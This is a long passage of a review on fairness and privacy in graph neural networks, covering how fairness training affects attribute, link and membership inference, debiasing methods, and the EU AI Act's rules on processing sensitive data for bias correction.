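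Pokec-n would be a good dataset for testing the proposition, because its edges are real friendships and few unconnected pairs are two steps apart. If the argument is right, GraphGini made those friendships easier for an attacker to infer. The GraphSAGE results suggest, however, that such a large drop in unfairness might not make the attack more successful. A test would need to attack the model before and after fairness training, and report the results for friends of friends separately from those for strangers.

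## Group fairness and the secrecy of sensitive attributes

When an attacker sees only a model's decisions, increasing statistical parity always reduces leakage of the sensitive attribute. This benefit is less certain when the attacker sees more than the decisions. Pursuing fairness can also reduce privacy, because developers usually need people's sensitive attributes to train a fair model or to check that it is fair.

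### What a decision reveals about a person's group

Suppose a lender approves a share a of women and a larger share b of men, so the statistical parity gap is b − a. An attacker learns whether the lender approved a person and guesses that person's sex. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates for women and for men, so an attacker who always guesses the larger group scores 50%.

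Any strategy comes down to two numbers: the probability g₁ of guessing "man" after an approval, and the probability g₀ of guessing "man" after a refusal. The attacker is right about a share g₁b + g₀(1 − b) of the men and wrong about a share g₁a + g₀(1 − a) of the women. The balanced accuracy is therefore

½[g₁b + g₀(1 − b)] + ½[1 − g₁a − g₀(1 − a)] = ½ + ½(g₁ − g₀)(b − a).

Since g₁ − g₀ cannot exceed 1, the balanced accuracy cannot exceed one half plus half the parity gap. The attacker reaches that limit by guessing "man" after every approval and "woman" after every refusal. If the lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, this attacker guesses correctly for 60% of the men and 50% of the women, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. If the gap is zero, knowing the decision does not improve the attacker's guesses.

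### Where the bound stops applying

Most models return a probability, which can reveal far more than the decision. Suppose a lender approves half of each sex, but the model gives men probabilities of 0.6 or 0.4 and women 0.9 or 0.1. The parity gap is zero, yet anyone who sees the probability can tell the person's sex. The bound still holds for probabilities if a stricter measure, the total variation distance, replaces the parity gap. This is the largest difference between the two groups in the chance that the output falls in any given set of values. Here it is 1, so the attacker can reach 100% accuracy.

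A GNN's internal representation of a node may contain even more information about a sensitive attribute than the model's decisions or probabilities do. If one number in the representation encodes sex and the final layer doesn't use it, the decisions and probabilities can both be perfectly fair while the representation still reveals sex.

In a graph, an attacker can also use data about other people. Suppose 100 friends, all of the same sex, apply to the lender with the 10-point gap. The attacker guesses that they are men if the lender approved more than 55 of them. If the decisions are otherwise independent, this guess is right about 84% of the time, compared with 55% for a guess based on one person's decision. An attacker who knows the friends' attributes may not need the model. Where 80% of edges join people of the same group, guessing that someone has the same attribute as a neighbour is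 right about 80% of the time, however fair the model is.

Equal opportunity protects a sensitive attribute less than statistical parity does because it only constrains decisions about people whose true label is positive. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and half of each group would repay a loan. The lender approves every man, but only the women who would repay. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the parity gap is 50 points, so an attacker who sees the decisions can guess applicants' sex with 75% accuracy.

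A developer may make a model fair with respect to one attribute when people want to hide a different one. For example, a model that treats people from two regions equally can still reveal their gender.

### How graph methods hide the attribute

Adversarial debiasing trains a GNN against a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the GNN's representations. The GNN learns to predict its labels while making the adversary fail. FairGNN, introduced in *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021), uses this approach. A GNN that defeats its own adversary may still reveal the sensitive attribute to a stronger one, and the training can be unstable. Developers often stabilise training by penalising the covariance between the attribute and the model's predictions, as FairGNN does, according to *MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024).

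However, a variable can have zero covariance with a sensitive attribute and still reveal it. Suppose a number is always 0 for women, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for men. Its covariance with sex is zero, but it reveals everyone's sex. Song and Palanisamy instead use distance covariance, which is zero only if the two variables are independent. This measure can also handle several sensitive attributes at once.

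Another approach is to mask features, which means removing them from the data. Removing the sensitive attribute alone is rarely enough, because other features correlate with it. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a GNN's averaging can also create such correlations. On the German Credit graph, one feature that had almost no correlation with gender became highly correlated with it after averaging.

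This can happen because averaging cancels out differences between individuals but keeps differences between groups. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Guessing someone's sex from the sign of their own value is right 54% of the time. If the model averages the values of 25 people of the same sex, the standard deviation drops to 0.2, and guessing from the sign of the average is right 69% of the time.

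Wang and colleagues therefore compared two ways of choosing which four features to mask. With all the features, a GCN on German Credit had a parity gap of 35.2 points. Masking the four features that correlated most with gender in the original data, including gender itself, reduced the gap to 11.4 points. Masking the four that correlated most after averaging reduced it to 8.3. By the bound above, an attacker who saw only the decisions could reach 67.6% with the original model and 54.1% with the model masked after averaging. The AUC of the model's own predictions fell from 74.1% to 72.8%. On the Credit graph, where averaging changed the correlations little, both choices reduced the gap only from 12.9 to 12.0 points.

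FairVGNN learns which features to mask. It gives each feature a probability of being masked and adjusts these probabilities until an adversary can no longer predict the sensitive attribute from the GNN's representations. It also limits the weights the GNN can place on features related to the attribute.

Developers can also use edge reweighting, which gives more weight to neighbours from groups that are rare in a person's neighbourhood. If someone has eight neighbours from their own region and two from another, each of the two could count four times as much as each of the eight. Both regions would then contribute equally to the average, and the result would reveal less about where the person lives. The developer has to know every neighbour's region to set these weights.

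### Leakage from debiased data

Song and Palanisamy tested whether removing bias from a graph's data makes attribute inference harder. They generated a graph of 2,500 people with two sensitive attributes, a major and a minor one, each with two values. They made two versions of the features, only one of which differed between groups, and did the same for the edges. The attacker had the features, edges and labels, and the sensitive attribute of 0.3% to 20% of people, and trained a small GCN to infer the attribute for everyone else.

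The attack was most accurate when both the features and the edges were biased, and about 10% less accurate when neither was. When the features were unbiased, edge bias made little difference.

That drop may understate the benefit. The larger group made up 80% of people for the minor attribute and 72% for the major one, so an attacker who always guessed the larger group would be right that often. If accuracy on the minor attribute fell from 90% to 80%, for example, the attacker would have lost the whole advantage the data gave them. But the result is close to a best case, because Song and Palanisamy generated the unbiased features without any difference between groups, which a method that repairs real data can't do.

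MAPPING, a method for real data, masks features that are strongly associated with the sensitive attribute, reweights the remaining features using distance covariance and an adversary, and then removes edges that contribute to bias. A developer can train any GNN on the resulting graph. On German Credit with a GCN, MAPPING reduced the parity gap from 31.4 to 4.5 points, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.8%.

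The MAPPING paper tests leakage only on German Credit, and reports that the method limits attribute inference even when the attacker already knows many people's gender. Most of the benefit came from its changes to the features, since it removed few edges.

The results were different when gender and age were both treated as sensitive. With a GCN, MAPPING reduced the parity gap for age from 28.6 to 4.9 points. But the attack on age worked about equally well on the original and the debiased data, and its accuracy rose quickly as the attacker learned more people's ages. The debiased data therefore still revealed age, even though the model's decisions had become much fairer. An organisation that publishes debiased data should test the data itself for such leaks, because a small parity gap in a model's decisions is weak evidence that the data hides sensitive attributes.

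### When the fair attribute and the hidden attribute differ

Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, studied the case in which one attribute should be fair and another should stay hidden. They used three social graphs:

- In the NBA graph, the nodes are about 400 basketball players and the edges are Twitter follows. The model predicts whether a player earns more than the median salary. Nationality (US or foreign) is the attribute for fairness, and age is the one to hide.
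- In the two Pokec graphs, the model predicts a person's occupation. Region is the attribute for fairness, and gender is the one to hide.

They trained GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models with several fairness methods. They measured leakage by how accurately the hidden attribute could be inferred from the GNN's representations, and also tested membership inference. The table summarises their results on attribute leakage.

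| Method | How it works | Leakage of the hidden attribute | Fairness and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | An adversary predicts the fairness attribute from representations | No significant overall effect | Fair; GCN kept its accuracy |
| Fair learning | An adversary predicts the fairness attribute from the model's output | No clear effect reported | Fair, with reasonable accuracy when the target is statistical parity |
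| Edge weighting | Neighbours from rarer groups count for more | No clear effect reported | Fair, with reasonable accuracy |
| Filtering | A penalty applies when representations break fairness constraints | Lower | Less fair than the others; large loss of accuracy |
| Embedding projection | A penalty applies when representations overlap with the attribute | Lower | Less fair than the others; large loss of accuracy |
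| Edge weighting with adversarial debiasing (NBA) | Both of these together | Lowest for GCN, joint lowest for GraphSAGE | Best overall fairness for GCN |
| Edge weighting with fair learning (NBA) | Both of these together | Joint lowest for GraphSAGE | Best fairness and accuracy for GraphSAGE |

Of the methods used alone, only filtering and embedding projection clearly reduced leakage, and they were also the least successful at making the model fair. Surma and colleagues found that more accurate models leaked more. These two methods may therefore have reduced leakage simply by making the representations less informative about everything, including the labels.

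The paper's conclusion is more pessimistic than its findings. It states that fairness methods often came "at the cost of reduced accuracy or increased privacy leakage". In its findings, the paper describes the loss of accuracy but does not name a method that increased leakage in general. It reports that adversarial debiasing had no significant overall effect on privacy and attributes the variation mainly to differences between the models. It also mentions a trade-off between fairness, privacy and accuracy for architectures other than GCN, so leakage may have risen in some cases and fallen in others.

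The specific findings deserve more weight than the general statement, but neither is strong evidence. The paper shows its leakage results as charts and reports no statistical test to support the word "significant". The NBA graph is also very small. Only 77.5% of the players have labels, and the test set is a quarter of those, fewer than 80 players. If the attack was scored on those players, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

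The design also makes a weak effect likely, because making predictions fair between regions removes information about region and affects information about gender only as far as the two are related. The study does not contradict the bound, which applies when the attribute used for fairness is also the one being hidden.

Surma and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could recover the fairness attribute from the representations. They describe this leakage as consistent across models, datasets and fairness methods, even though most methods achieved small parity and opportunity gaps. If "consistent" means that leakage barely changed, the fair models still encoded nationality and region, although their decisions no longer depended on these attributes.

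### Training and checking with few or randomised attributes

Calculating a parity gap requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and adversarial debiasing requires the same information to train its adversary. An organisation that wants to treat people fairly therefore has a reason to collect the data those people may most want to keep private. A thief or a curious employee could then read it directly.

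FairGNN reduces the amount of sensitive-attribute data needed. It trains an estimator on the few people whose attribute is known, and uses the graph and the other features to predict the attribute for everyone else. The adversary then learns from these predictions. But an attribute inference attack makes the same kind of prediction, and the estimator works best where the attribute is easiest to infer. The developer may therefore infer the religion of people who declined to state it.

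FairGNN also does not always reduce the parity gap. In Song and Palanisamy's comparison with a GCN, it reduced the gap on German Credit from 31.4 to 24.4 points but increased it on Credit from 9.0 to 12.3.

Dai and Wang extended the method to NT-FairGNN in *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information* (2022). NT-FairGNN handles sensitive attributes that are both scarce and private. For example, people may randomise their answers before sharing them, so that each person reports the wrong group with some probability ρ. The developer can still train on these answers.

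Randomised answers make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the model gives positive predictions to a share a of one and b of the other. Among people who report belonging to the second group, a share 1 − ρ really do and a share ρ belong to the first. The observed rates are

- (1 − ρ)b + ρa for those who report the second group, and
- (1 − ρ)a + ρb for those who report the first.

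The difference between them is (1 − 2ρ)(b − a), so the observed gap is 1 − 2ρ times the true one. This assumes that answers are flipped independently of the prediction.

At a privacy budget of ε = 1, people report the wrong group with probability 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%, and the measured gap is 0.46 times the true gap. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the observed rates are 57.3% and 52.7%, a gap of 4.6 points instead of 10. A measured gap of 5 points means a true gap of about 11.

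The shrinkage is worse when one group is small, because most of the people who report belonging to it are actually from the large group. If the true minority is 10% of the population, the measured gap at ε = 1 is 0.19 times the true gap, so a measured gap of 5 points means a true gap of about 26.

An auditor who knows ρ and the group sizes can correct the observed gap by dividing it by the factor, but this also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 people in each reported group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for the observed gap and about 4.8 for the corrected gap. The auditor would need nearly five times as many people to regain the original precision.

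In training, the shrinkage matters less if the developer can bring the observed gap to zero, because the true gap is then also zero, apart from chance. If the developer only keeps the observed gap within a tolerance, the shrinkage matters more, because a 5-point limit in the randomised data allows a true gap of 11 points.

The simple correction also fails when a model has predicted the attributes, as in FairGNN, because the prediction errors are not random. An estimator that relies on neighbours will often misclassify people whose friends mostly belong to another group, and a GNN may treat those same people differently because it averages over the same neighbours.

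### Fairness without demographic data

Some organisations can't collect sensitive attributes. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US lenders, whom the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires to be fair without asking applicants about their race, religion, nationality or sex. The paper proposes a method that reduces unfairness without this information, and reports that on three real graphs it was fairer than earlier methods and predicted about as well.

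However, some methods that don't ask people for the sensitive attribute still use it by inferring it. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) classifies *fairGNN-WOD* among the methods that first predict people's demographics and then enforce fairness between the predicted groups. A related method in *Towards Fair Graph Learning Without Demographic Information* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also infers the missing attributes. These methods avoid storing people's answers, but an organisation would still have to protect the guesses they produce.

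Wrong guesses can also make a model less fair. Zhu and colleagues tested Fairwos, another method that generates substitute attributes, on one of the Pokec graphs with a GNN design called GIN. The parity gap was 6.5 points with Fairwos and 3.6 without it, although results with Fairwos varied widely between runs.

Grad2Fair does not predict anyone's group. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error on a person would respond to small changes in the data. Zhu and colleagues found that among people whom a model misclassifies, gradients can differ between demographic groups. The method has two stages:

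1. It trains a model on the people about whom that model is already most confident. This exaggerates the model's bias towards patterns that suit the majority.
2. It trains a new model in which the people misclassified by the first one count for more, with the largest weights for those with the largest gradients.

On Credit with a GCN, Grad2Fair reduced the parity gap from 11.9 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%. On one of the Pokec graphs, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. The Credit result is less certain than it looks because the gap varied between runs by about as much as its average.

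For both of these graphs, Zhu and colleagues left out the first stage after finding that the method worked better without it. The datasets include the sensitive attributes, so they could see that the model was fairer. A lender without those attributes could not have made the same choice, so its results may be worse than those reported.

Checking the result is harder still. Zhu and colleagues propose GradDist, a measure of bias that needs no demographic data. It finds the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients and divides the distance between them by the distribution's full range. On three sets of synthetic graphs, its correlation with the amount of bias built into the data was between 0.87 and 0.90. But they did not validate it on real graphs, and it covers only attributes with two values.

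GradDist also doesn't identify which groups the peaks represent. They might be men and women, young and old people, or simply easy and difficult cases. A low value might suggest that a model treats people alike in general, but it can't show that the parity gap for race is below 5 points. Checking that requires knowing the race of at least a sample of people, or having a good substitute for it. Zhu and colleagues also report that gradients sometimes reveal people's groups accurately, so an organisation should not assume that gradients are safe to share.

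### What EU law allows

The European Union now explicitly permits some use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. Article 10(5) of its AI Act originally gave this permission only to companies that develop high-risk AI systems, called providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

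Article 4a covers the "special categories" of personal data in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and nationality are not special categories, so the article does not cover most of the attributes in the experiments above, and the ordinary rules for personal data apply to them.

Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new article extends this permission to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These additional organisations may rely on it only if the bias is likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for bias.

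All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
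- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as systems for credit scoring of individuals, now start on 2 December 2027. Under the regulation, providers may use the permission before then to prepare.

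The first condition affects the case for methods that seek fairness without demographic data. If these methods could establish that a model is fair to a particular ethnic group, an organisation would find it hard to argue that it needed people's ethnic origin. They can't yet do that, so the organisation can still make this argument. The ban on access by other parties may make independent audits harder, because an outside auditor would apparently have to rely on the organisation's own calculations. Deletion is also a problem because a model's parity gap can change as its users change. To measure the gap again, the organisation would have to collect the data again and justify doing so.

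## How privacy risk is spread across groups, and what fairness training does to it

A model can leak more about some groups than about others. Suppose a lender's data covers 900 citizens and 100 foreign nationals, and an attacker tries to work out which of them were in the training set. The attacker is right 52% of the time for citizens and 80% of the time for foreign nationals. The overall accuracy is 54.8%, so a test that reports only the average would suggest the model leaks very little. A second model, on which the attacker is right 54.8% of the time for both groups, would get the same result, although it exposes foreign nationals far less.

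Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, measure this inequality as the difference in risk between the most and the least exposed group:

gap = max risk(G) − min risk(G), over all groups G.

A group's risk is the average of the attacker's success rates on members of the training data and on non-members, so a risk of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing. The gap in risk between groups is 0.28 for the first model and 0 for the second. A developer should report each group's risk as well as the gap, because raising the risk to citizens would also close the gap.

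### Which connections are easiest to steal

In *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of nodes that have the same predicted label with pairs that have different ones. They proved, for a simplified GNN with two classes, that the two kinds of pair differ in how exposed they are to link stealing.

The proof compares how much an edge changes the distance between two nodes' representations. Suppose the features average 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and every node has four neighbours, three of them from its own class. One layer replaces each node's value with the plain average of the node and its neighbours. A node from the first class then has a value of 0.2 and a node from the second has 0.8, a distance of 0.6. If an edge joins these two nodes, each node's average also includes the other,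 so the values become 0.33 and 0.67 and the distance falls to 0.33. Two nodes from the first class both have 0.2 without an edge between them and 0.17 with one, so their distance is zero either way.

An edge between classes therefore leaves a much clearer trace than an edge within a class. An edge within a class still leaves a small trace, because nodes of the same class differ individually and the edge removes some of that difference. The example suggests which kind of pair is more exposed, but the theorem states only that the exposures differ.

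Zhang and colleagues then ran the simplest link-stealing attack on GCNs trained on ten graphs. These are the attack's AUCs with Euclidean distance:

| Graph | Same predicted label | Different predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Ogbn-Arxiv (citations) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| German Credit (clients) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
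| Credit (clients) | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| COX2 (chemistry) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| DHFR (chemistry) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Enzymes (chemistry) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Proteins (chemistry) | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Pairs with different labels were more exposed on seven of the ten graphs. On Credit, pairs with the same label were more exposed, by about 25 points. An attacker had a fair chance of telling whether an edge joined two clients with the same prediction, but could do little better than guess when the predictions differed. The edges in both credit graphs come from similarities between clients, so the way the edges were built can't explain the reversal alone. A developer therefore has to measure which pairs are more exposed on each graph.

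Exposure can also vary within each kind of pair. On Cora, it varied widely with the classes of the two papers, and one combination of classes was the most exposed of all the different-label pairs under all eight distance measures. Exposure also depends on the GNN's design. With cosine distance on Cora, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.93 for a GCN but 0.61 and 0.70 for GraphSAGE, perhaps because GraphSAGE samples neighbours and so memorises less of the graph.

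Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that uses this inequality. The ordinary attack flags a pair of nodes as connected if their predictions are more similar than a single cut-off. The new attack keeps this cut-off for pairs with the same label and sets a stricter one for pairs with different labels, because most of those have no edge. The attack's accuracy on different-label pairs rose by an average of 29.9 points on Proteins and 18.4 on COX2, but fell by 1.9 on Cora.

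These gains are weak evidence of how many connections the attack reveals. Because the second cut-off is stricter, the new attack avoids some false alarms but finds no edges that the ordinary one misses. On Credit with cosine distance, accuracy on different-label pairs rose from 66% to 92%, although the AUC for those pairs was only 0.53. An attack that weak can reach 92% only by answering "no edge" almost every time. Its accuracy over all pairs stayed at 50.1%. Avoiding false alarms helps an attacker who plans to act on the results, but the AUCs are better evidence of unequal exposure.

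Discussions of fairness usually concern groups that aren't defined by predicted labels. In *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied subgroups of links, such as those between LGBT users of a social network. They found clear differences in exposure between subgroups across various GNNs and graphs. Using statistical and causal analysis, they traced these differences partly to three structural properties of the subgroups. Density, the share of possible connections in a subgroup that exist, had the largest causal effect.

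Density could affect privacy risk because a GNN averages each person's features with those of their neighbours. Each neighbour contributes a third of the average if someone has two neighbours, but only 1/21 if they have 20. A single connection therefore has more influence on the predictions where people have few connections, which may make that connection easier to detect.

Zhong and colleagues propose a defence called FairDefense, which randomises the graph's edges with a set probability at each training step to bring the densities of the subgroups closer together. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the possible connections exist in one subgroup and 2% in another, and each pair of nodes has a 5% chance of switching between connected and unconnected. The densities become 14% and 6.8%, so the first subgroup is about twice as dense as the second instead of five times.

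Zhong and colleagues report that FairDefense reduces the differences in exposure more than existing defences do, and offers a better trade-off between protection and accuracy. But the model's predictions might suffer more for people in the sparser subgroup. In the illustration, 72% of that subgroup's connections are false after the flips, compared with 32% in the denser one, so the model would average people in the sparser subgroup mostly with strangers. FairDefense limits this effect by drawing new random edges at each step, so that no false connection lasts throughout training. A developer who uses it should still compare accuracy between subgroups.

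### Fairness by memorising a small group

Methods like FairDefense aim to make exposure more equal. Ordinary fairness training aims only to make predictions more equal, and Chang and Shokri (2020) argue in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* that it can make exposure less equal. Their study and the other two studies of fairness training described below used data without a graph.

Their argument starts with a group that a model predicts badly because the group is small or its members vary a lot. Fairness training requires the model's error rate on this group to match its error rate on other groups. If the model can't find a general pattern that fits the group, it can still meet the requirement by memorising the group's training records. Its error on those records then falls, but its error on new people from the same group hardly changes, and membership inference exploits this difference.

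Chang and Shokri mainly studied equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity that requires groups to have equal error rates both among people whose true label is positive and among those whose true label is negative. They divided people into four subgroups by sensitive attribute and true label. The attacker guesses that a person was in the training data if the model's error on that person is below a threshold set separately for each subgroup.

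In their first experiment, they generated 2,500 records and used half for training. The smallest subgroup had about 50 records, 25 of them in the training half. Fairness training changed a neural network's results for this subgroup as follows:

- Accuracy on training records rose from 47.8% to 81.2%.
- Accuracy on new records rose from 41.6% to 53.8%.
- The attacker's success rate rose from 60.7% to 68.3%.

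Nearly two thirds of the improvement on training records did not extend to new ones, as expected from the argument. The attacker's success rate for the other three subgroups changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, but some individuals became far more exposed, including one whose record saw the rate rise from 63% to 93%.

Chang and Shokri also trained decision trees on three real datasets, covering bank customers, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and law students. The table shows the privacy risk for the subgroup they call unprivileged, for which the ordinary model makes poor predictions, and the difference in risk between the most and least exposed subgroups.

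| Data and sensitive attribute | Risk, ordinary model | Risk, fair model | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 0.611 | 0.644 | 0.129 | 0.186 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| Law school, race | 0.711 | 0.818 | 0.216 | 0.303 |
| Law school, gender | 0.724 | 0.788 | 0.210 | 0.269 |

The unprivileged subgroup's risk rose in all five cases, and the gap widened in four. However, the unprivileged subgroup is not always a disadvantaged minority. In the law school data with race as the attribute, it consists of people from the larger racial group (84% of the records) who had the rarer of the two outcomes. The people who lose privacy to fairness training are therefore those whose outcomes are hard for the model to predict, whatever their social position.

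The size of the effect depended on how much the model could memorise. In the law school data, with race as the attribute, fairness training raised the subgroup's risk from 0.561 to 0.583 for decision trees with at most five levels of questions, from 0.711 to 0.818 for trees with at most ten, and from 0.874 to 0.955 for trees with at most 15.

Two further results on the generated data support the explanation. Equal opportunity left the smallest subgroup's risk nearly unchanged (0.607 before and 0.605 after) because everyone in that subgroup was negative, so the constraint did not apply to them. A method that adjusts a finished model's decisions reduced the subgroup's risk from 0.639 to 0.550. It equalised the error rates without requiring the model to memorise anyone, by making worse decisions about another subgroup, whose training accuracy fell from 85.6% to 48.4%.

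Chang and Shokri's way of measuring risk exaggerates the exposure of small subgroups. For each subgroup, they used the true membership labels to choose the threshold that best separated members from non-members. In a small sample, some threshold will usually look good by luck. Even if a model leaks nothing, the best threshold will be right 57.9% of the time on average for 25 members and 25 non-members, and 51.9% for 500 of each. The ordinary model's risks for the three larger subgroups, between 0.52 and 0.53, are almost exactly what luck would produce if the threshold was chosen separately for each model.

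Part of any measured gap between a small and a large group may be due to luck. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing thresholds on one set of people and measuring success on another. Luck does not explain the effect of fairness training, because the samples were the same size before and after. It also does not explain the law school results, since that subgroup has about 450 records and luck alone would give a risk of about 0.53.

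### When fair models leaked less

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with face images. They trained neural networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The training images had nine people of one gender for each person of the other. The researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to treat the genders alike, and tested how well attackers could infer whether an image was in the training data and what gender the person was.

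| Attack on CelebA | Ordinary model | Fair model | Both models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, from predictions | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gender, from predictions | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Gender, from internal representations | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

Attackers who saw only the fair model's outputs were worse at telling training images from new ones than attackers who saw only the ordinary model's, because fairness training had made the model less confident about most of its training images. But attackers who saw both models' outputs did better than those who saw either alone. Fairness training tends to raise the model's scores for one group and lower them for another, so the change in a person's score contains information that neither score does. The earlier bound on what a decision reveals about a person's group applies to one output at a time, so an attacker who compares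 two outputs can exceed it.

The added risk was small for membership inference, at 0.8 points above the ordinary model alone, but large for inferring gender from predictions, at almost 19 points. Part of this added risk may come from having two models to query. But the attacks improved as the difference in fairness between the two models grew, which suggests fairness training itself contributed.

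An attacker could get both sets of outputs by recording a service's predictions before and after the company corrects a bias. Tian and colleagues note that an attacker could even prompt the correction by reporting the bias. The company can reduce the risk by never releasing the old model's predictions, but that is impossible if people have already used them. Differential privacy also weakened the attacks, although it can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

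These results do not refute the argument about memorising small groups, because Tian and colleagues report attack accuracy only for all images together. For example, suppose nine tenths of the attacked images show the majority group, and fairness training reduced the attacker's accuracy from 60% to 52% for the majority but raised it from 58% to 64% for the minority. The average would then fall from 59.8% to 53.2%, exactly as they report. These group figures are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the published results.

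Suleymanov and colleagues reported results by subgroup. They applied five fairness methods to six real datasets and one synthetic dataset, using decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks. They ran three membership attacks, including a version of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). In LiRA, the attacker trains many imitation models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which set's confidence on that record is closer to the target model's. Their version compares each record only with others from the same subgroup.

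| Fairness method | How it works | Effect on membership risk |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Balances the groups' rates of favourable labels in the training data | Small reductions in some cases; higher for some subgroups with neural networks |
| Reweighing | Makes records from under-represented subgroups count for more | Small but fairly steady reductions |
| Disparate impact remover | Changes features so that they reveal less about the sensitive attribute | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower |
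| Exponentiated gradient | Enforces a fairness constraint during training | Largest reductions with random forests; poor results with the other two models |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Adjusts a finished model's probabilities | Close to guessing, with unpredictable changes in accuracy between subgroups |

No method consistently raised or lowered the risk. This conflicts less with Chang and Shokri's findings than it seems to, because they mainly applied exponentiated gradient to decision trees and a neural network, the same two types of model for which Suleymanov and colleagues found it did badly. Both studies also found that adjusting a finished model lowers the risk.

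Smaller subgroups were consistently more exposed, with or without a fairness method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with a calculation in which one record's effect on the model's output is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of its subgroup. If a model learns about a subgroup mainly from that subgroup's own records, one record provides 4% of the information for a subgroup of 25 but only 0.2% for a subgroup of 500. Two of their attacks choose thresholds by the same method as Chang and Shokri, so part of the difference between subgroups is probably luck. Averaging their results over 20 runs reduces random variation but does not remove the bias from choosing thresholds this way.

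The same calculation shows why reweighing could raise or lower a group's membership risk. Counting a record twice doubles its direct influence on the model. But if the model then learns a better general rule for the subgroup, its errors shrink, and each record has less effect on it. Fairness training seems to raise a group's membership risk when it improves the fit to the group's training records much more than it improves predictions for new people in the group. A developer can check for this before running any attack by comparing the model's accuracy on each subgroup's training records with its accuracy on new people in that subgroup.

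### What connections between people change

None of these three studies included a GNN, and there are several reasons their results may not apply to one. One is that a GNN's prediction for a person depends on that person's neighbours. This might help a small group, because the model can draw on the neighbours' features instead of memorising each person. It might also spread the privacy risk, because memorising one person changes the model's predictions for the people around them.

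Another reason is that members and non-members of a graph's training data are not interchangeable. In an ordinary table of independently drawn records, replacing a training record with an unused one gives an equally likely dataset. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, proves that this need not hold if a GNN learns from only part of a graph. The training data then records each person's connections only to other people in the sample, so replacing one person also changes the recorded neighbourhoods of everyone connected to the old person or the new one. The way the data was collected can therefore reveal who was in it, even if the model itself leaks nothing. As a result, a tester can't use the standard method of converting an attack's success rate into a minimum value for a model's privacy budget.

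Khosla compared two ways of collecting a training graph. Random sampling picks nodes independently, while snowball sampling starts with a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours. In a random 10% sample of the Cora citation graph, nodes had 0.32 connections on average, compared with 1.68 in a snowball sample of the same size and 3.90 in the full graph. But snowball samples favour well-connected nodes and leave out parts of the graph, and models trained on them often predicted new nodes less well.

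Membership risk also depends on the edges that an attacker supplies with a query. When Khosla gave a trained model the edges between training nodes and other nodes, its accuracy on new nodes rose closer to its accuracy on training nodes. Membership risk changed considerably, but not always in the same direction, and across the experiments it could rise or fall independently of the gap between the two accuracies. Chang and Shokri's argument relies on that gap to connect memorising with leakage, so the connection may be weaker in graphs, which would also make the check on subgroup accuracies less reliable for a GNN.

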